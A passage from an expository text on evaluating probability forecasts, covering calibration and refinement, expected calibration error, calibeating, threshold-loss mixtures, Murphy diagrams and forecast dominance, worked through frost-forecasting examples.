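| Forecast | Nights | Nights with frost | Frequency | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| All | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.032 | 0.216 | 0.248 |

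This forecaster knows something about frost, because it is more than twice as common on nights when she says 0.9 as on nights when she says 0.1. But she is so overconfident that saying 0.44 every night would have given her a slightly lower Brier loss, 0.246. If she had given the observed frequency of frost for each group of nights, her loss would have been 0.216.

Foster and Hart regard the refinement score as the measure of expertise, because a forecaster lowers it by recognising patterns. If rain nearly always lasts for exactly two days, someone who has noticed this can put the second days of rain into a separate bin. If nine in ten days in that bin are rainy, its refinement score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a bin in which half the days are rainy. Splitting a bin never raises the refinement score, and changing a bin's label doesn't affect the score unless the change merges two bins.

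DeGroot and Fienberg prove that a forecaster's total score splits this way under every proper scoring rule, not just the squared one, and the tangent picture shows why. The average loss in a bin is the height, at r, of the tangent drawn at v, which is H(r) plus the divergence of v from r. The calibration error is therefore the average divergence, and the refinement score is the average of H(r). For the frost forecaster, the logarithmic rule gives a calibration error of 0.123 and a refinement score of 0.623, for a total of 0.746. Saying 0.44 every night would have given a total of 0.686. Foster and Hart (2026) add in *Proper Calibeating* that the best label for a bin is its frequency under every proper rule, so correcting the labels cannot increase the loss under any of them.

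### Measuring calibration from data

The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gap |v − r| instead of its square. For the frost forecaster it is 0.16. She uses only three different probabilities, so each bin holds at least twenty nights. But a statistical model may give every patient in a hospital a slightly different risk. Each bin then holds one patient, so the frequency in it is 0 or 1, and the measured error is large even if the model is good.

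Analysts therefore group neighbouring forecasts into bins, such as everything from 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. The measured error depends on where they draw the boundaries. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half. The frequency of rain is 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, so her expected calibration error is 0.2. If one bin covers both forecasts, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.5, and the binned error is zero. With a boundary at 0.5, the measured error is 0.2 again.

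Narrow bins can make even a perfect predictor look miscalibrated, because each bin contains few cases. If a bin contains ten cases, each with a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average. With a thousand cases, the average gap falls to 0.013. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias of the binned estimate, for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases, and use them to work out how many bins minimize the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the forecasts on one part of the data and measures how much it lowers the loss on the rest. A badly fitted correction can only make this estimate smaller, so noise no longer makes a good predictor look miscalibrated.

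The expected calibration error can also jump when forecasts barely change, and more data will not fix this. Suppose that it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always says 0.5, so her expected calibration error is zero. If she instead says 0.501 on the days when it will rain and 0.499 on the others, each forecast moves by only 0.001, but her expected calibration error rises to 0.499, because it always rains when she says 0.501 and never when she says 0.499. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) restates a theorem that, for any small ε, forecasts within distance ε of perfect calibration can have an expected calibration error of at least 1/2 − ε.

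The theorem comes from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), which proposes the distance to calibration as a steadier measure. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, defines it as the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them calibrated. In this example, the distance is at most 0.001. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* adds that the expected calibration error behaves better if the true frequency varies continuously with the forecast, but in this example it does not vary continuously.

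The change lowers the Brier loss only from 0.250 to 0.249, but it shifts the whole loss from refinement score to calibration error, because the tiny differences between forecasts now separate the days perfectly by outcome. The sum is therefore much less sensitive to small changes in the forecasts than either part is, and a large calibration error may mean only that a forecaster has information that her forecasts barely reflect.

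### Calibration without knowledge

In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even if she knows nothing about what produces it. She needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, and a way to randomise. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result could not be true. Foster and Vohra had a technical report in 1991 but did not publish the paper until 1998.

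The randomising is essential. If the forecaster's method is deterministic, an opponent who knows the method and controls the weather can work out each forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less, and keep it dry whenever the forecast is higher. Every forecast then differs from the frequency of rain in its bin by at least 0.5. If the forecaster draws her number at random, the opponent may know the odds of each number but has to choose the weather without knowing which one she will draw.

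Hart's proof treats this as a game between the two. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may itself be random. Each morning she can calculate the probability of rain, given everything that has happened so far, and announce it rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced numbers. Two kinds of error remain:

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N).
- Luck makes the frequency in a bin of n days differ from the average probability by at most about 1/(2√n). If T days fall evenly into N bins, n is T/N and this error is ½√(N/T), which is no more than 1/(2N) once T reaches N³.

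Her expected calibration error is then at most 1/N, and Hart shows that this still holds if the days fall unevenly.

The forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy, but the game has finitely many days and finitely many possible forecasts, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If she has a good reply to each random strategy of the opponent, she also has a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. That strategy guarantees an expected error of at most 1/N after N³ days, no matter what the weather does. The bound is 0.1 after a thousand days and 0.01 after a million.

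The minimax theorem proves that such a strategy exists but does not construct one. Other proofs do, for example by a method that Foster and Hart call forecast hedging. For each number v that she may announce, the forecaster keeps a running total of the outcomes minus v on the days when she announced it. A positive total means that it rained on more than a fraction v of those days. If some number's total is exactly zero, she announces that number. Otherwise, because the total for 0 cannot be negative and the total for 1 cannot be positive, there must be two neighbouring numbers where the lower has a positive total and the higher has a negative one. She picks one of the two at random. Rain moves the chosen number's total away from zero if it is the lower one and towards zero if it is the higher one, and dry weather does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected effects nearly cancel whether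 or not it rains. She therefore needs very little randomness, perhaps only a choice between 0.50 and 0.51.

Hart's guaranteed error after T rounds shrinks as 1/T^(1/3). Hu and Wu cite a 2021 proof by Qiao and Valiant that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about 1/T^0.472. Later work has narrowed the gap between these two rates. The task is far harder when there are many possible outcomes. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that, with enough possible outcomes, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

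Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise, since someone who knows nothing can pass it. They recommend the Brier loss, because no method can guarantee a low one without knowledge. For example, if it rains each day with probability 1/2, independently of other days, no forecaster can expect a Brier loss below 0.25. Poor calibration is still worth correcting, but good calibration shows only that the forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the forecaster may have learned those probabilities from past results.

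### Calibeating

A forecaster who adopts one of these methods gets her labels right but discards whatever she knew about the weather. Foster and Hart ask whether she can correct the labels and keep the sorting. In retrospect, she can easily do this by replacing each label with the frequency in its bin. Doing it day by day looks harder, because she has to announce each forecast before she knows the final frequencies, which may drift.

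Their solution involves two forecasters, a reference forecaster and a new one who speaks second. Each day has three steps:

1. The reference forecaster announces a number, say 0.7.
2. The new forecaster looks up all the earlier days on which the reference said 0.7.
3. She announces the frequency of rain on those days. If there are none, she may announce anything.

Suppose again that it rains only on odd days, but the reference forecaster gets the pattern backwards, saying 25 per cent on odd days and 75 per cent on even days. His Brier loss is 0.5625. On each of the first two days, the new forecaster has not seen his forecast before, so she says 50 per cent and loses 0.25. On the third day he says 25 per cent. It rained the only other time he said that, so she says 100 per cent. She is right that day and every day after, although she has no theory of the weather and has learned only whether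 it rains when he gives each forecast.

Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because the new forecaster beats the reference's Brier loss by the amount of his calibration error. If the reference has used k different numbers in t days, then

0 ≤ (new forecaster's Brier loss) − (reference's refinement score) ≤ k(ln t + 1)/t.

The proof considers one bin at a time. When the bin's nth outcome arrives, the sum of squared distances from the bin's average rises by (1 − 1/n) times the squared distance between that outcome and the previous average. The new forecaster announced the previous average, so her loss is the whole squared distance. Her loss therefore exceeds the rise by 1/n of the squared distance, which is at most 1/n. Over n outcomes, the excess totals at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1. Adding up the bins and dividing by t gives the bound.

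This argument does not require the weather to follow a stable pattern or the frequencies to settle down. It holds even if an opponent chooses both the weather and the reference's forecasts. But the guarantee can take a while to become useful. The frost forecaster uses three numbers and has a calibration error of 0.032. If her record continues in the same way, the bound falls below 0.032 only after about 700 nights. Starting each bin with one imaginary night of half a frost divides the bound by four, which shortens the wait to about 140 nights. Foster and Hart prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error in the long run, at least when the reference uses a single number.

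The method also needs a reference forecaster who repeats his forecasts. If he never uses the same number twice, every bin contains only one day, so the new forecaster has no earlier outcomes in that bin to learn from. The same difficulty arises with several references. The new forecaster can calibeat all of them at once by treating each combination of their forecasts as a bin, but three references who each use eleven numbers produce 1,331 combinations. After ten years of daily forecasts, the bound is still above 3, which is uninformative because a Brier loss cannot exceed 1. Foster and Hart give more complicated methods with smaller errors for this case.

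The new forecaster may not be calibrated, so someone else might calibeat her. To prevent this, she can run a separate calibration method, such as forecast hedging, within each of the reference forecaster's bins. She then has to randomise, and her error bound grows because she must track every pair of his and her forecasts. The resulting forecasts are calibrated and still match his refinement score, up to a small rounding error.

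### What calibration is worth to users

If the fruit grower with the threshold of 0.2 trusts the frost forecaster, he heats on the nights when she forecasts 0.4 or 0.9 and not on the nights when she forecasts 0.1. Over the hundred nights he spends 50 on heating (1 a night) and loses 75 to frost (5 on each of 15 nights), 125 in all. Frost came on 30 per cent of the 0.1 nights, which is above his threshold, so he should have heated on those nights too, for a total of 100. The neighbour, whose threshold is 0.6, heats only on the 0.9 nights, and would have done the same if he had known the true frequencies.

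The grower's excess cost of 25 is his regret relative to the best rule that assigns one action to each forecast. Foster and Hart prove that a user's average regret of this kind equals the forecaster's calibration error under the proper scoring rule derived from the user's decision problem. The refinement score is what the user would still have lost if he had acted on correct labels, and the calibration error is the rest of his loss.

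They then show that a method calibrated under the quadratic rule is calibrated under every bounded proper rule. Under a bounded rule, the divergence between a label and a frequency is at most a constant times the gap between them, so the calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of the quadratic one, and vanishes when the quadratic one does. A method is therefore calibrated if and only if no user with a bounded utility who trusts its forecasts has long-run regret. The result fails for the logarithmic rule, which is unbounded. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0 on one day in a thousand, and sees rain on that day, adds only 0.001 to her quadratic calibration error but has an infinite logarithmic loss.

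Some users need only a weaker guarantee than calibration, that trusting the forecasts is no worse than having none. The grower didn't get even that, since she could have ignored the forecaster and heated every night for 100. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, propose a measure of only this failure. For each bounded proper rule, they compare the forecaster's total loss with that of someone who announces the overall frequency every day. The U-calibration error is the largest amount, over all such rules, by which the forecaster's loss exceeds the other. If this error grows more slowly than the number of days, no user with a bounded utility who trusts the forecasts does noticeably worse, on average, than with the best fixed action. They also show that doing well under a single rule, such as the Brier loss, does not guarantee this for every user.

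U-calibration is weaker than calibration. The forecaster who says 75 per cent before every rainy day and 25 per cent before every dry one has a U-calibration error of zero, because no user would do better by assuming a 50 per cent chance every day. But someone who acts only when the chance of rain exceeds 80 per cent never acts, though she would have acted on every rainy day if the forecast on those days had been 100 per cent. U-calibration is also easier to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method whose average U-calibration error shrinks like 1/√T, faster than is possible for the expected calibration error.

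Hu and Wu keep the full requirement of calibration but measure departures from it by how much users lose. Their calibration decision loss is the largest average gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could have made if the forecaster had used the correct labels. It is zero only for a calibrated forecaster. They prove that it lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. It can be much smaller than the expected calibration error because a wrong label does harm only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of a user's threshold. The forecaster who says 0.4 and 0.6 when the frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8 does no harm to someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not, but when she says 0.4 she misleads someone who takes one when the chance exceeds 0.3.

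Suppose that 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 different numbers, and that the frequency of rain at each number differs from it by 0.1. The expected calibration error is then 0.1. A user who guesses rain or no rain, and loses 1 for each wrong guess, is misled only by forecasts between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the user's average regret is at most 0.02. Hu and Wu use this effect to design a method whose calibration decision loss shrinks like (log T)/√T, whatever the outcomes. When miscalibration is measured by the harm it does, calibration can therefore be achieved nearly as fast as U-calibration, although it is a stronger requirement. Both rates are faster than is possible for the expected calibration error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) likewise treats a low calibration decision loss as a meaningful guarantee, because it limits every user's regret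 at once.

These guarantees concern a forecaster's labels. Calibeating also involves her sorting, and it carries over less easily from one scoring rule to another. Foster and Hart (2026) give a ten-day example in which one calibrated forecaster calibeats another under the quadratic rule but not the spherical rule. However, announcing running frequencies works for every proper rule whose losses change gradually with the forecast, though it can fail badly for a user with a sharp threshold.

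Suppose the reference always gives the same forecast, and the weather alternates between dry and rainy, starting with a dry day. The new forecaster begins with 0.5 and then forecasts the running frequency of rain, which is below 0.5 after each dry day and exactly 0.5 after each rainy day. A user who bets on rain when the forecast is at least 0.5, and against it otherwise, bets on rain before every dry day and against it before every rainy day, so he loses every bet. If he had made the same bet every day, he would have lost only half the time.

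A stronger property, complete calibeating, does carry over to every bounded proper rule. It requires the new forecaster's labels to be right within every combination of her forecast and the reference's. If she says 0.6, it must rain 60 per cent of the time both on days when the reference said 0.2 and on days when he said 0.9. Running a separate calibration method in each of the reference's bins achieves this in the long run, up to rounding. Foster and Hart prove that complete calibeating is equivalent to guaranteeing every user with a bounded utility no regret from trusting the new forecaster and nothing to gain from also consulting the reference.

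## Comparing two predictors under every loss at once

A fruit grower starts heating when the forecast probability of frost reaches 0.2. Two forecasters who are always on the same side of 0.2 as each other are equally useful to him, even if their Brier losses differ widely. We can therefore compare forecasters one threshold at a time, and the results together determine how they compare under every proper scoring rule.

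If the grower heats and there is no frost, he wastes 1. If he doesn't heat and frost strikes, he loses 5 instead of the 1 he would have spent on heating, so the mistake costs him 4. Only the ratio of these two costs affects how forecasters rank, so we can divide both by 5 to get 0.2 and 0.8. For the neighbour, whose heaters cost 3, the costs are 0.6 and 0.4. In general, the threshold loss for θ belongs to a user who acts when the forecast exceeds θ. The loss is θ for a false alarm, 1 − θ for a miss, and zero for the right choice.

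If the event has probability p, the expected loss is θ(1 − p) from acting and (1 − θ)p from not acting. The second minus the first is p − θ, so acting is better when p is above θ, and the wrong choice adds |p − θ| to the expected loss. Since a forecast of p leads every user to the right choice, the threshold loss is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because any other forecast on the same side of θ gives the same expected loss.

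### Every proper rule as a mixture of thresholds

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method of comparison that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. It rests on a theorem about yes-or-no events: every proper rule is a weighted mixture of threshold losses. Suppose the rule assigns no loss to a forecaster who was certain and right, which we can arrange by subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome. Then, under mild conditions, there is a weight w(θ), never negative, such that

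S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ, over thresholds from q to 1,

S(q, 0) = ∫ θ w(θ) dθ, over thresholds from 0 to q.

The first line adds up the misses. If the event occurs after a forecast of q, the users with thresholds of q or more failed to act. The second line adds up the false alarms of the users with lower thresholds.

The curve H(p), the expected loss of an honest forecast, shows why such a weight exists. For a single threshold loss, the curve is a tent that rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to θ(1 − θ) at p = θ, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1. Its slope drops by exactly 1 at the peak. Adding up many small tents produces a smooth concave curve, and the weight on each threshold is the curvature there, meaning the rate at which the slope falls. We can build any concave curve that is zero at both ends this way, and the curve's tangents determine the rule.

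The Brier loss has weight 2 at every threshold. If the event occurs, the loss is the integral of 2(1 − θ) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the loss is the integral of 2θ from 0 to q, which is q². The Brier loss is therefore twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the event occurs. Users with thresholds below 0.7 act and lose nothing. The rest don't act, and their losses bring the average over all users to 0.045, half the Brier loss of 0.09.

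The logarithmic rule has weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)). In the first integral, the factor 1 − θ cancels, leaving the integral of 1/θ from q to 1, which is −ln q. In the second, θ cancels, leaving the integral of 1/(1 − θ) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q). Like the curvature, this weight is far larger near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so the rule gives heavy weight to users who act on a small chance of disaster. The spherical rule's weight is largest in the middle. It equals 1/r³, where r = √(θ² + (1 − θ)²), so it falls from 2.83 at a threshold of 0.5 to 1 at either end. Zero-one loss puts all its weight on the single threshold 0.5.

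The theorem also shows how a rule penalises a wrong forecast. If the truth is p and the forecast is q, only users with thresholds θ between the two choose wrongly, and each loses |p − θ|. This explains why the Brier and logarithmic rules ranked forecasts of 0.01 and 0.25 differently when the truth was 0.1. With the first forecast, users with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1 choose wrongly, and with the second, those with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.25 do. The second group covers a wider range, but the logarithmic rule gives much more weight to the first.

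*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extends the theorem to forecasts of a mean. Suppose an investor can pay θ for a share that will turn out to be worth y, and buys it if the forecast x is above θ. If θ falls between x and y, she makes the wrong choice and it costs her |y − θ|. Every loss consistent for the mean is a mixture of these losses, weighted by the curvature of the convex function φ in Savage's formula. One of Patton's families of losses has weight e^(aθ), which emphasises high prices when a is positive and low prices when a is negative. Forecasts of events with three or more outcomes seem to have no comparably simple set of basic losses. Ehm and colleagues cite results in convex analysis which suggest that the set would be too large to be useful.

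### Dominance and the Murphy diagram

One predictor dominates another if its expected loss is at least as low under every proper scoring rule. By the mixture theorem, every such rule is a weighted mixture of threshold losses, so it is enough to compare the two predictors' expected threshold losses at each θ between 0 and 1. If the first predictor's loss is never higher at any θ, it is never higher under any mixture. The first predictor must also meet this condition to dominate, because each threshold loss is itself a proper scoring rule.

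Ehm and colleagues plot each predictor's average threshold loss against θ and call the result a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for weather forecasts in 1977. One predictor dominates another if its curve is never above the other's. The area under a predictor's curve is half its Brier loss. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, counts Murphy diagrams among the most popular tools for checking insurance prices.

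For a finite record, it is enough to compare the two curves at each probability that either forecaster used, and just below it. As θ moves between two neighbouring forecast values, no user's action changes, so the numbers of false alarms and misses stay the same and both curves are straight lines. If one line is at or below another at both ends of an interval, it is at or below it throughout.

Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters of 21 world events, using artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers had made to resemble their real data. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. Forecaster 3 had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each beat all the rest at some thresholds, one of them only between 0.02 and 0.04.

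In a comparison of recession forecasts over 186 quarters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters did better at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates, but the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. The survey's panel had news from within the quarter that the model lacked.

### A ten-day example

Foster and Hart give a small example in which two proper rules rank two calibrated forecasters differently. Here the event is frost, and the forecasters are b and c.

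| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Frost came on one of the five nights when b forecast 0.2 and on four of the five when b forecast 0.8. It came on three of the six nights when c forecast 0.5, and c was right on the other four nights, when it forecast 0 or 1. Each forecaster's loss is therefore the average of H over its forecasts.

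The Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for b and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for c, so c is better. The spherical loss is 1 − √0.68 = 0.1754 for b and 0.6 × (1 − √0.5) = 0.1757 for c, so b is better.

We draw the Murphy diagram by counting the mistakes a user makes at each threshold. A user who follows b with a threshold below 0.2 acts every night and has five false alarms, for an average loss of 5θ/10. With a threshold from 0.2 up to 0.8, the user acts on the last five nights and has a miss on night 1 and a false alarm on night 10, for an average loss of (1 − θ + θ)/10 = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8 or more, the user never acts and has five misses. A user who follows c has three false alarms if the threshold is below 0.5 and three misses otherwise.

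| Threshold θ | Average loss following b | Average loss following c | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/5 | 0.5θ | 0.3θ | c |
| 1/5 to 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.3θ | c |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.3θ | b |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.3(1 − θ) | b |
| 2/3 to 4/5 | 0.1 | 0.3(1 − θ) | c |
| 4/5 to 1 | 0.5(1 − θ) | 0.3(1 − θ) | c |

The curves cross at 1/3 and 2/3, so neither forecaster dominates. Under the Brier loss, b gains 0.017 from the middle third of thresholds and c gains 0.027 from the rest, which leaves c ahead by 0.01. The spherical rule gives more weight to the middle, just enough to put b ahead. The logarithmic rule gives heavy weight to the ends, and c wins with a loss of 0.42 against b's 0.50. Foster and Hart add that b stays ahead across a family of spherical rules whose weight is increasingly concentrated around 0.5. In the limit, b's loss is 0.2 and c's is 0.3, which are their shares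 of wrong guesses when each guesses the outcome it considers more likely.

The two fruit growers also disagree about whether b or c is better. The grower with the threshold of 0.2 spends 8 if he follows c, because he heats on eight nights and loses nothing to frost. Following b would cost him 10. His neighbour, whose threshold is 0.6, spends 20 if she follows b. If she follows c, she heats on two nights for 6 and loses a total of 15 to frost on three others, which adds up to 21.

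### Forecasts that lie closer to the truth

We can sometimes establish dominance without drawing any curves. If one predictor's forecast, r, lies between a rival's forecast, q, and the true probability p* in every case, then r is at least as good as q under every proper loss.

Suppose q ≤ r ≤ p*. The two forecasts lead to different actions only for users with thresholds q ≤ θ < r, who act if they follow r and don't act if they follow q. Since θ < r ≤ p*, acting is the right choice and lowers the expected loss by p* − θ. If instead p* ≤ r ≤ q, the same argument shows that not acting is right. Following r is therefore at least as good as following q in every case and at every threshold, so it is also at least as good when averaged over cases and thresholds.

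Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove the result from the concave curve instead. As q moves towards p*, the value at p* of the tangent drawn at q never increases. They use the result to study which predictors can serve many losses at once. Ehm and colleagues give a version for means and other features of a distribution. In one of their examples, the outcome is a signal plus noise, and a confused forecaster reports the signal with its sign reversed. Zero always lies between the reversed signal and the true one, so an uninformed forecaster who always predicts zero dominates the confused one.

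Here p* must be the probability given everything that either forecaster uses, and the condition must hold in each case separately. It is not enough for one forecaster to be closer to p* on average, or even in every case if the two forecasts are on opposite sides of p*, as in the example with forecasts of 0.01 and 0.25.

An uncalibrated forecaster can dominate a calibrated one in this way. If it rains on every odd day and never on even days, forecasts of 75 per cent on odd days and 25 per cent on even days lie between the truth and a calibrated 50 per cent, so they are at least as good under every proper rule. Casacuberta and colleagues show that the dominating forecaster can even be wrong on average. A forecaster who says 100 per cent on odd days and 50 per cent on even days still dominates one who always says 50 per cent, although the first forecaster's average is 75 per cent and it rains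 half the time.

### Forecasters who are not calibrated

The betweenness condition requires us to know p* in each case. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* gives an exact condition that depends only on how each forecaster's own forecasts relate to the outcomes. Let X be the forecast, and let R be the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. The expected threshold loss is then

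(1 − θ) P(y = 1) − E[max(X − θ, 0)] − E[(R − X) if X > θ, otherwise 0].

The first term is the same for all forecasters. The second measures how far the forecasts rise above θ, so forecasts that vary more reduce the loss. The third corrects for poor calibration, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster but adds to the loss of one whose high forecasts are too high. One forecaster dominates another when its total is no higher at any θ. The formula also holds for forecasts of a mean if the first term is changed to match.

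The overconfident frost forecaster from the earlier table shows how the terms work against each other. She said 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 when the frequencies were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Her rival said 0.44 every night. At a threshold of 0.2, the spread term is 0.25 for her and 0.24 for the rival, so her varied forecasts give her an advantage of only 0.01. Her forecasts of 0.9 were too high by 0.2 on 30 per cent of nights, which adds a penalty of 0.06, so the rival wins by 0.05. At a threshold of 0.6, the spread term is 0.09 for her and zero for the rival, so she wins by 0.03 despite the same penalty.

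Repeating this comparison at every threshold shows that she is better between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rival is better from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9. Outside these ranges they tie, because they lead users to the same actions. Her Brier loss is slightly worse, so we couldn't tell from it alone that users with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 do better with her.

Variation in a forecast may also be noise. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* gives an example in which the outcome is A's forecast plus an independent error, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Forecaster B adds noise, also with variance 1, to A's forecast. The outcome is then on average only half of B's forecast, so B is not calibrated. B's expected squared error is 2, compared with 1 for A and 2 for someone who always forecasts 0. At a threshold of 0, B's spread term is larger than A's, at 0.56 against 0.40, but the calibration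 term subtracts 0.28, which leaves B with 0.28. A dominates B because A's forecast is the true conditional mean and the noise is unrelated to the outcome.

A can also dominate B when both forecasts contain noise. Suppose each forecaster reports the true conditional mean, m, plus an error that is symmetric around zero and unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. If A's error is less likely than B's to exceed any given size, A dominates B. The betweenness condition doesn't cover this case, because B's error may be smaller on a given occasion, but there is a short proof that considers each threshold θ separately. If m is below θ, the forecast misleads the user only when the error exceeds θ − m. By symmetry, the chance of that is half the chance that the error's size exceeds θ − m, which is smaller for A. The same holds when m is above θ. Two statistical models fitted to the same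 data may approximately satisfy this condition if one estimates the same relationship more precisely.

The paper gives further conditions for forecasts that are jointly normal with the outcome and have the right overall mean. A can then dominate B only if A's forecasts correlate at least as strongly with the outcome. If the two forecasts are equally variable, the one with the higher correlation dominates. For inflation in the current quarter, professional forecasters and a rule that repeats the latest known figure both appear to overstate movements. When the forecast rises by one point, inflation rises on average by only 0.90 points for the professionals and 0.47 for the rule. The professionals' forecasts also vary less, and the estimates meet one of the paper's sufficient conditions for the professionals to dominate, although neither forecast is exactly calibrated.

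### When the curves cross

If neither predictor dominates, any overall ranking depends on the weights given to different thresholds. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the weights should reflect the decisions a person expects to face. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. She doesn't yet know which decisions will arise, but she can average the forecast's losses across them. By Schervish's theorem, this average is a proper scoring rule. On this view, any proper rule could be right for someone, depending on the decisions she expects to face.

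Suppose the two fruit growers can afford only one subscription between them. Over the ten nights, following b would cost them a total of 30 and following c would cost 29, so they should choose c. If the neighbour's orchard were three times as large, the totals would be 70 for b and 71 for c, so they should choose b. The weight on a threshold therefore depends on both how many people have it and how much is at stake there.

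The choice of weights can weaken the well-known finding that a crowd's average forecast beats most individual forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 forecasters of world events with their crowd's average. Under the Brier loss, the average beat 519 of them. Under a rule that emphasised low thresholds (α = 0.4 and β = 3.45 in their family), it beat only 333, just over half. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave too little warning of the changes that did happen.

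They also found that the exact weights often mattered less than where the weight was centred. When false alarms made up between about 0.2 and 0.8 of the combined severity of false alarms and misses, the ranking of the forecasters hardly depended on how tightly the weight was concentrated around that point. The results varied more at more extreme shares. An evaluator who can roughly estimate the relative severity of the two mistakes may therefore not need to defend a precise formula for the weights.

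Sometimes nobody can choose the weights. A national weather service has many kinds of users, and companies may keep their costs secret. Ehm and colleagues accept Patton's advice to announce a single loss whenever forecasters are to be rewarded, but recommend Murphy diagrams for cases like these. When they compared professional forecasts of consumer-price inflation with a survey of households, the professionals did better at low thresholds and the households at high ones, a pattern that a single score would have hidden. They suggest this may be because the household survey better matched the high inflation before 1992, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

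When neither predictor dominates, choosing only one may also be a mistake. In the ten-day example, b and c are each uncertain on most nights, but together they determine the outcome. Whenever c's forecast was 0.5, frost came if b's was 0.8 and not if it was 0.2. On the other four nights, c's forecast was certain and correct. If the same ten nights repeated indefinitely, as Foster and Hart suppose, a grower with both forecasts could learn this pattern and make no further mistakes.

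## When one calibrated forecaster is more informative than another

If two forecasters are both calibrated, dominance under every proper scoring rule means that the worse forecaster's forecasts are, statistically, a noisy version of the better one's. DeGroot and Fienberg use this idea to define refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could add random noise to them and produce calibrated forecasts that use each number as often as B does. A is more refined than B if, in addition, A and B use some numbers with different frequencies.

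In symbols, let a(x) and b(y) be the shares of cases in which A says x and B says y. The noise is a set of probabilities h(y | x), the chance of announcing y after A has said x. For every y it must satisfy

Σ h(y | x) a(x) = b(y) and Σ h(y | x) x a(x) = y b(y),

where both sums run over A's forecasts x. The first equation gives the new forecasts the right frequencies, and the second makes them calibrated.

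Suppose A says 0.1 on 40 nights and 0.9 on another 40, while B says 0.3 on 40 nights and 0.7 on 40. An assistant passes on A's forecasts over a bad telephone line. Three times out of four, 0.1 arrives as 0.3 and 0.9 arrives as 0.7. One time in four, 0.1 arrives as 0.7 and 0.9 arrives as 0.3. On average, the 80 nights look like this:

| | A said 0.1 | A said 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives as 0.3 | 30 nights, 3 frosts | 10 nights, 9 frosts | 40 nights, 12 frosts |
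| Arrives as 0.7 | 10 nights, 1 frost | 30 nights, 27 frosts | 40 nights, 28 frosts |

Frost comes on 30 per cent of the nights when the garbled forecast is 0.3 and on 70 per cent of the nights when it is 0.7, so the garbled forecasts are calibrated and have B's frequencies. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes the process as a noisy channel and adds that it does not reproduce B's actual forecast on a given night. B may use quite different instruments and may not know of A.

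### Equivalent conditions

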